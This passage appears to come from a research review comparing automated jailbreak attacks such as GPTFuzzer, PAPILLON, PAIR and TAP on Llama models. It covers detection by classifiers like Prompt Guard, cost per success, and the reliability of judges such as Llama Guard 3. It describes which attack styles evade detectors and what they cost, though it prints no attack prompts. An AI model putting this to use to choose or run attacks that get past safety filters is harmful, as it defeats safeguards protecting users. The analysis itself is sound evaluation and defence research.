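Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, stopped almost every GPTFuzzer attack but few from PAIR or TAP. Chu and colleagues attribute this to GPTFuzzer's human-written seeds. Prompts derived from a fixed set of templates resemble one another and differ from ordinary requests, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. PAIR and TAP start without templates and produce more varied and natural text.

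Schwartz and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how many prompts each detector flagged. Prompt Guard flagged all of GPTFuzzer's prompts but only 22% of TAP's. The original Llama Guard flagged 82% of GPTFuzzer's and 58% of TAP's. The perplexity filter flagged 31% of GPTFuzzer's prompts, although it had made no difference to GPTFuzzer's success in the other study. The two teams may have set different thresholds.

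Neither study included PAPILLON, and Gong and colleagues didn't test it against Prompt Guard, the detector that separates the two groups most sharply. PAPILLON's prompts are fluent, tailored to the question and built without human-written seeds, which suggests that they would evade detection about as well as those of PAIR and TAP. But all its templates come from a few fixed instructions that favour role-play and fiction, and the second stage reuses those that have worked. If that gives them a recognisable style, a classifier could learn it, as it did with the human-written templates.

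A detector trained on naturally worded jailbreaks can catch similar ones. Schwartz and colleagues retrained Prompt Guard on 1,079 natural-sounding jailbreaks from their own attack, GAP, and 1,087 harmless prompts. Its detection rate rose from 16% to 70% for GAP and from 22% to 66% for TAP. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that its specialised detector stopped 94% of jailbreak prompts from ten kinds of attack, while three existing detectors stopped between 29% and 57%.

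Retraining improved Prompt Guard's detection, but the retrained version raised many false alarms. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, it caught 88.4% of the harmful ones. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only 0.326. It follows from these two figures that about one flag in five was correct, so the filter blocked roughly four harmless prompts for every harmful one it caught.

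## An independent comparison with GPTFuzzer in 2026

Martignago and colleagues, of Santa Catarina State University in Brazil, ran PAPILLON and GPTFuzzer on the same model and got the opposite result from Gong and colleagues. GPTFuzzer succeeded almost four times as often as PAPILLON, at about a sixth of the cost. They presented the study in 2026 at SBSeg, the Brazilian cybersecurity symposium, in a workshop for undergraduate research.

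### Set-up and results

The target was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers randomly drew three harmful questions from each of the six categories in HarmBench, a widely used test set, for a total of 18. They also tested AttnGCG, a version of GCG that pushes the model to pay more attention to the added string of characters and less to its safety instructions.

Each method had 500 iterations per question, five times PAPILLON's default. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the helper model for both GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON. Because these two have different judges, Martignago and colleagues used a third, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, for the final score. A question counted as jailbroken if Llama Guard 3 classified a reply to it as unsafe.

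| Method | Questions jailbroken (of 18) | Target queries | Running time | Helper-model cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 (83%) | 9,000 | 3 h 9 min | $0.47 | $0.03 |
| PAPILLON | 4 (22%) | 6,600 | 5 h 47 min | $2.70 | $0.68 |
| AttnGCG | 1 (6%) | not reported | 6 h 26 min | none | none |

AttnGCG has no helper model, but it needs a powerful graphics card and access to the target's weights.

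### Why PAPILLON cost more

PAPILLON's bill was nearly six times GPTFuzzer's and bought about a quarter as many successes, so each success cost about 22 times as much.

Most of the difference in the bills comes from how each method uses a new template. GPTFuzzer wrote one template per iteration and tried it on all 18 questions, so 500 iterations produced 9,000 target queries. PAPILLON wrote each template for a single question and discarded it if it failed. It made 9,033 requests for mutations alone. Its other 7,825 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo presumably went to its second-level judge, which GPTFuzzer doesn't have. PAPILLON's requests averaged 225 tokens against GPTFuzzer's 578, but it made about ten times as many.

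Sharing templates saves money only when there are several questions. Running GPTFuzzer for 500 iterations on one question would still cost about $0.47, whereas PAPILLON costs $0.15 per question, so PAPILLON is cheaper for up to three questions. Sharing saves a lot of money for a developer testing a model on hundreds of questions, but not for an attacker who wants one answer.

The large query budget also made PAPILLON look worse. Gong and colleagues recommend 100 queries per question because they saw little benefit beyond that. Most of PAPILLON's queries in this test went to questions it never solved. With 100 queries each, the 18 questions would have cost at most about $0.74. Even if all four successes had come within that limit, each would have cost $0.18, about six times GPTFuzzer's cost per success.

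These costs exclude the target model, which ran on the researchers' own server. Attacking a paid model would add the cost of 600 target queries per success for GPTFuzzer and 1,650 for PAPILLON. GPTFuzzer's longer prompts would offset part of the savings from its lower query count.

### Why an empty pool hurts against a resistant model

Martignago and colleagues attribute GPTFuzzer's lead mainly to its human-written templates. They report a pool of 25 templates instead of the original 77, and suggest that some of these may already work on Llama 3.1 with little mutation.

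PAPILLON has to find its first working template itself. If the first stage fails on nearly every question, the second stage starts with few templates or none. Expand, the mutator that had helped most on GPT-4, then has little to adapt, so it is of little use on the models that are hardest for PAPILLON to jailbreak.

GPTFuzzer also got more information from each template because it tried the template on 18 questions, which gave MCTS-Explore a range of rewards to compare. In a PAPILLON search on a single question, every result is a failure until the first success, which ends the search.

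Another team's results on the same target fit this explanation. For a survey of jailbreaks in AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on an agent that used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write its answers. They took 50 questions from AdvBench, used GPT-5 mini as the judge and checked its verdicts by hand. AutoDAN, which starts from human-written jailbreaks, succeeded on 76% of the questions, compared with 22% for PAIR and 40% for TAP, which start without templates. AutoDAN also has the advantage of access to the target's token probabilities, so its seeds may not fully explain its lead. GCG failed on every question, much as AttnGCG did in the Brazilian study.

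A more direct check would be to send the 25 templates to Llama 3.1 unaltered, which takes only 450 queries for 18 questions. Martignago and colleagues don't report such a test, so it isn't clear how much of GPTFuzzer's score came from its search and how much from its seeds. They propose starting PAPILLON with human-written templates, which would show whether the empty pool is what held it back.

Their other explanation is that Llama 3.1 belongs to a newer and better-aligned family than the models in PAPILLON's original tests. This can't be the full explanation, because PAPILLON had succeeded on most questions for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is even newer.

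### When the helper model refuses

GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused to write a template for a question, which used up part of PAPILLON's budget for that question. Martignago and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini, a newer OpenAI model, but it refused much more often, so they went back to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

PAPILLON's design causes this problem by giving its helper the harmful question, which GPTFuzzer doesn't do. The researchers don't give a refusal count, but refusals may partly explain why PAPILLON made 9,033 mutation requests and sent only 6,600 prompts to the target.

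Switching to a less strict open model, such as the two that Gong and colleagues tried, would probably help. Martignago and colleagues suggest a local helper to save money, but leave it for future work.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

GPTFuzzer beat PAPILLON by 11 questions, and PAPILLON beat AttnGCG by three, so one more success or failure could not change the ranking. Martignago and colleagues are too cautious when they warn that it could because there were only 18 questions.

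The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 61% to 94% for GPTFuzzer and 9% to 45% for PAPILLON, but they don't overlap. They assume that the results for different questions are independent, which is doubtful for GPTFuzzer because one lucky template can succeed on many questions. The researchers report only one run of each method, and a second run might give quite different scores. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 11 questions.

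### Unequal chances to pass the final judge

The larger doubt concerns how the researchers chose replies for Llama Guard 3 to check. GPTFuzzer continued after its first success, so it could collect several accepted replies for the same question, and the researchers passed these to Llama Guard 3 until it confirmed one. PAPILLON stopped at its first success, so the researchers could pass on only its best attempt for each question. AttnGCG also had one reply per question.

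Extra chances help a method whether the final judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent. Offering 20 harmless replies instead of one then raises the chance of a false success from 5% to 64%. If Llama Guard 3 recognises only 30% of real jailbreaks, offering ten instead of one raises the chance of getting credit from 30% to 97%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also warn that choosing among many replies can amplify a judge's false positives.

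PAPILLON's query count suggests that it didn't lose many successes this way. A search that used its full budget would have sent 500 queries, and the 18 searches sent 6,600 in total, so at most 13 of them can have sent 500. At least five must have sent fewer, but PAPILLON got credit for only four successes. The fifth short search may have found a reply that PAPILLON's judge accepted and Llama Guard 3 rejected, or refusals may have used up some of its budget. If the shorter searches averaged 100 queries, there were six of them. Even if all six counted as successes, PAPILLON would still be far behind GPTFuzzer's 15.

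The unequal treatment probably did more to raise GPTFuzzer's score than to lower PAPILLON's. But PAPILLON had another disadvantage that the query count doesn't reflect. During the search, its own judge may have rejected harmful but irrelevant replies that Llama Guard 3 would have counted. GPTFuzzer's more lenient judge would have accepted them. When PAPILLON's judge had accepted nothing, Martignago and colleagues recorded a failure without checking the replies with Llama Guard 3.

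It would have been fairer to score only the first reply each method accepted, or to score every reply from both. Martignago and colleagues published the target's replies and Llama Guard 3's verdicts, so other researchers can at least judge those replies again with a different model.

### How reliable is the judge?

Martignago and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare Llama Guard 3's verdicts with human ones. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for a related judge, which searches for refusal phrases and passes the remaining replies to a Llama Guard model. They hand-labelled 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, leaving out obvious refusals. The judge classed all of them as failed jailbreaks, so it missed every successful one. Its accuracy was still 78% because most of the replies were failures.

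Huang and colleagues point out that guard models work from a fixed list of risk categories, and that the story or other framing around a harmful answer can mislead these models. Llama Guard 3 can't have been as strict in the Brazilian study, because it confirmed jailbreaks for 15 of GPTFuzzer's questions there. But it may have missed many others, and as the example above shows, a judge that misses jailbreaks most hurts a method with one chance per question.

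Llama Guard 3 can also give different verdicts on the same material. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges. They first counted an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, then required ten in a row. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points in these tests, and the largest drop they reported overall was 30 points. When they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, the first and tenth results were the same.

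The order of the attacks didn't change under the stricter rule, which is mildly reassuring for the Brazilian ranking. However, Monteuuis and colleagues used only ten prompts and applied the same rule to every attack. If Martignago and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 with some randomness, it would have favoured GPTFuzzer, because GPTFuzzer had repeated chances.

Changing to a better-known judge might not settle the matter. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods on human-labelled replies, including Huang and colleagues' 330. On those 330, StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a reply is, had an F1 score of 85.0%, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured 37.5%. Mu ran StrongREJECT with an uncensored version of Qwen, an open Chinese model, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. Readers therefore can't judge how strict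 a judge was from the name of its method alone. Mu didn't test Llama Guard.

### How much the test conditions matter

GPTFuzzer's success rate was much lower than 83% in another result from 2026. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), a paper on query-efficient attacks, reports a rate of 3% on Llama 3 8B, also with questions from HarmBench. That test allowed only 25 queries per question. If each further batch of 25 queries had the same 3% chance of success, 500 queries would bring the rate to about 46%, so the larger budget could explain about half the gap. The slightly different model, the different judge, the sharing of templates between questions and the repeated rechecks could all have contributed to the rest.

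Such large differences don't necessarily mean that either team made a mistake. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Jailbreak Foundry* that the success rate depends on the combination of dataset, model, judge and test protocol. They rebuilt 30 published attacks and tested each under the conditions of its original paper. Their success rates were on average only 0.26 points above the published ones, although larger differences in both directions may have cancelled out.

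Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same dataset and judge. The attacks' success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. Which kind of attack worked best also depended on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that refined their prompts using the target's replies averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that tried independent variations. On GPT-5.1, the refining attacks averaged 26.8% and the independent variations 50.9%. A ranking from one small Llama model may therefore not hold on other targets.

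Changing the number of replies each attack gets can reverse their ranking, even on the same model. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, one that repeatedly rewrites a question and one that wraps it in nested fictional scenes. Rewriting won by 64% to 32% when it had up to 25 replies per question and the fictional attack had one. When each had up to five, the fictional attack won by 66% to 16%. The second comparison also gave rewriting fewer separate starting points, so the number of replies may not be the only cause.

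Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often an attacker can succeed by repeating a question. They sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful questions, with no jailbreak, 100 times each. Their strictest judge accepted at least one reply for half of the questions, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. They used the default randomness setting of Ollama, the software Martignago and colleagues used to run Llama 3.1 for GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON. There is no similar baseline for Llama 3.1, so some of the successes in the Brazilian study could be due to repetition rather than to the templates. But repetition can't have been enough for most questions, since PAPILLON failed on 14 of them after hundreds of attempts.

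### Later tests of PAPILLON

Few other researchers have tested PAPILLON. *SafeBehavior* (2025) used it as one of five main attacks to evaluate a defence. Mia and colleagues included PAPILLON in their survey but left it out of their experiments. They noted that its developers had evaluated it mainly on English prompts and models.

No one appears to have published a test of PAPILLON on a current frontier model. Such models resist most automated attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that the most effective type of attack succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of harmful requests to three recent Anthropic models.
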